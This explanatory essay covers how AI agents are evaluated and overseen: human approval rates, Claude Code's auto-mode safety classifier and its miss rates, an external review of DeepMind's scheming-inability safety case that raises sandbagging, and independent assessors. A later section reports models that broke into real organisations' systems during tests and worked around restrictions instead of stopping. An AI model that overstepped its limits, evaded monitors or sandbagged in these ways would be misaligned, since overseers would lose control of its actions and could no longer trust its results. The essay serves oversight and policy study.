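Ordinary work is messier than METR's self-contained tasks, which a computer can mostly score. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how its agents perform in its own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated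 from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. A regulator who applied a benchmark figure to a workplace could therefore go badly wrong, though the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the tasks differ.

### Ninety-seven per cent approval

The obvious way to check agents is to have a person approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally worked this way, asking before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans.

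As with VioGén, the Spanish police tool, the approval rate alone can't show whether people were careless, so Anthropic planted errors. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

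The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but a developer whose own database was at risk might have checked even more carefully.

Anthropic also ran the 1,053 commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 (89 per cent). It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 (89.6 per cent), so adding the testers to the check would hardly have helped. The testers did worse on the commands that the check missed, catching about 5 per cent of them compared with 13.6 per cent of all commands.

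This check is the core of "auto mode". Anthropic introduced it as a preview in March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. Edits within the project and actions that only read files mostly go ahead without review. A separate AI model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanation, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

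In an early test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about four in every 1,000. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

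Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run longer, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

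### How experienced users supervise

Even before auto mode, users were giving up on prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among newer users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

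Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions may also reflect harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures do not measure how many dangerous actions experienced users catch.

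The same study found that people were less involved in more complex work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude Code partly compensated by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic could not tell whether it stopped at the right moments.

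Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its later experiment with planted commands supports that view. But Anthropic would instead require that people be in a position to monitor and intervene, which would permit oversight in name only unless someone measured whether people did so.

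A rule could instead require human approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic used an AI model to estimate that 0.8 per cent of the actions in its study of customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, a person would review eight of every 1,000 actions and could spend several minutes on each. The agent's developer would still have to show that the software identifies irreversible actions correctly.

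### Reviewing a developer's safety case

A user can decide whether an agent may delete a file, but not whether the model behind it was safe to release. Developers have begun to write safety cases to address that second question. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that a model could cause such harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

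*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers from outside the company spent about one day a week for three months examining the case. Using the car industry's three factors of severity, exposure and controllability, they judged that the possible harm called for very rigorous evidence, which they did not find.

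The reviewers objected that the argument relied too much on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so it should also stop an AI without exceptional stealth. The reviewers replied that the safety case did not specify what this oversight was, and that an AI can work faster than an employee and on a larger scale. Many copies of it can also make the same mistake, and it can produce more than people can realistically review. The people checking it are also subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure.

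They cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 as a counterexample. A faulty update to security software got through without anyone hiding it and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The comparison is imperfect because a reviewer might notice the bad intent behind sabotage, while an accident has none. Still, a single change passed ordinary controls and did enormous damage, which casts doubt on the claim that those controls prevent severe harm.

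The reviewers also objected to relying on tests of the product alone. Tests show how a model behaved at one time, on particular tasks. Aviation, carmaking, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about the organisation, including how it develops and changes its products. Barrett and colleagues thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming.

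DeepMind may not have meant the case to be relied on this heavily. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or published it only as research. They praised it as unusually explicit, and they could criticise it only because DeepMind had published it.

The review is dated April 27, 2026, twelve days after METR published a time horizon for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model. A three-month review can easily finish after the developer has moved on to a newer model. The reviewers therefore want safety cases to state how long they remain valid and what results would invalidate them, especially since developers are working to improve some of the abilities the case assumes a model lacks.

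### Outside assessors and their terms

A review can start earlier if the reviewers already work inside the company. Anthropic announced an arrangement like this in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
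| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's terms cover more organisations, but the agreed scope could leave out anything an assessor didn't know to ask about. The terms are still an improvement on June, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published.

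Redaction can matter a great deal even if the company can't veto a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it showed.

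Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Unlike a bank, however, an AI company that invites its assessors can end their access.

### Tests that reached the real world

In 2026, some of Anthropic's tests caused problems outside the company, although testing is supposed to find problems before outsiders can be hurt. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

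A second report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), described unintended actions that models took on real websites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An agent's actions during a test can affect people outside it, unlike the wrong answers of a model that only answers questions, so the test environment also needs assurance. Before each run, someone who didn't set up the environment could confirm that its computers can't reach the internet, and a separate monitor could halt the test if they connect. Checking for a connection is much easier than predicting an agent's behaviour, because engineers can do it directly.

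But testers who isolate an agent from the internet can't observe how it treats real websites and people, so they have to build convincing copies.

### Should the law require evaluation?

Three major proposals from members of Congress would make evaluation depend less on companies' goodwill, though none was law on December 4, 2026. According to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

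The case for a legal duty is that companies now decide who examines them and what the public may read. A government evaluator could see the evidence that Anthropic redacted without passing it to competitors. A rule that applied to every company would also keep careful companies from falling behind rivals that skipped the tests, at least within the United States.

Critics can accept all this and still object to writing today's measurements into law. A statute might, for example, require special approval for any model with a 50 per cent time horizon above 24 hours. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended well above and below that threshold, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the model needed approval. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how the evaluator counted cheating. Measures of judgement are even less mature. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated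 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, although newer models came closer.

A fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time, for example from one hour when the law passed to 32 hours when those measures took effect.

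These objections apply more to fixed scores than to a duty to be evaluated. Congress could legislate the requirements that don't depend on a particular benchmark, such as access for evaluators, isolated test environments, and reports of incidents and redactions. The regulator could then update the measures as better ones appear. METR's time horizon evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, so an evaluation need not delay a release for long, although a full review of a safety case would.

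But, as in the Patriot case, a duty to run tests achieves little if no result can stop a release. A rule could require developers to state beforehand which results would delay a model, just as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case proposed that safety cases state what would invalidate them. The regulator would then have to judge whether those limits were strict enough, which is difficult without standards of its own. The FRONTIER Act would avoid locking in a poor measurement, but it would leave the regulator to work out what makes a model dangerous enough to block.
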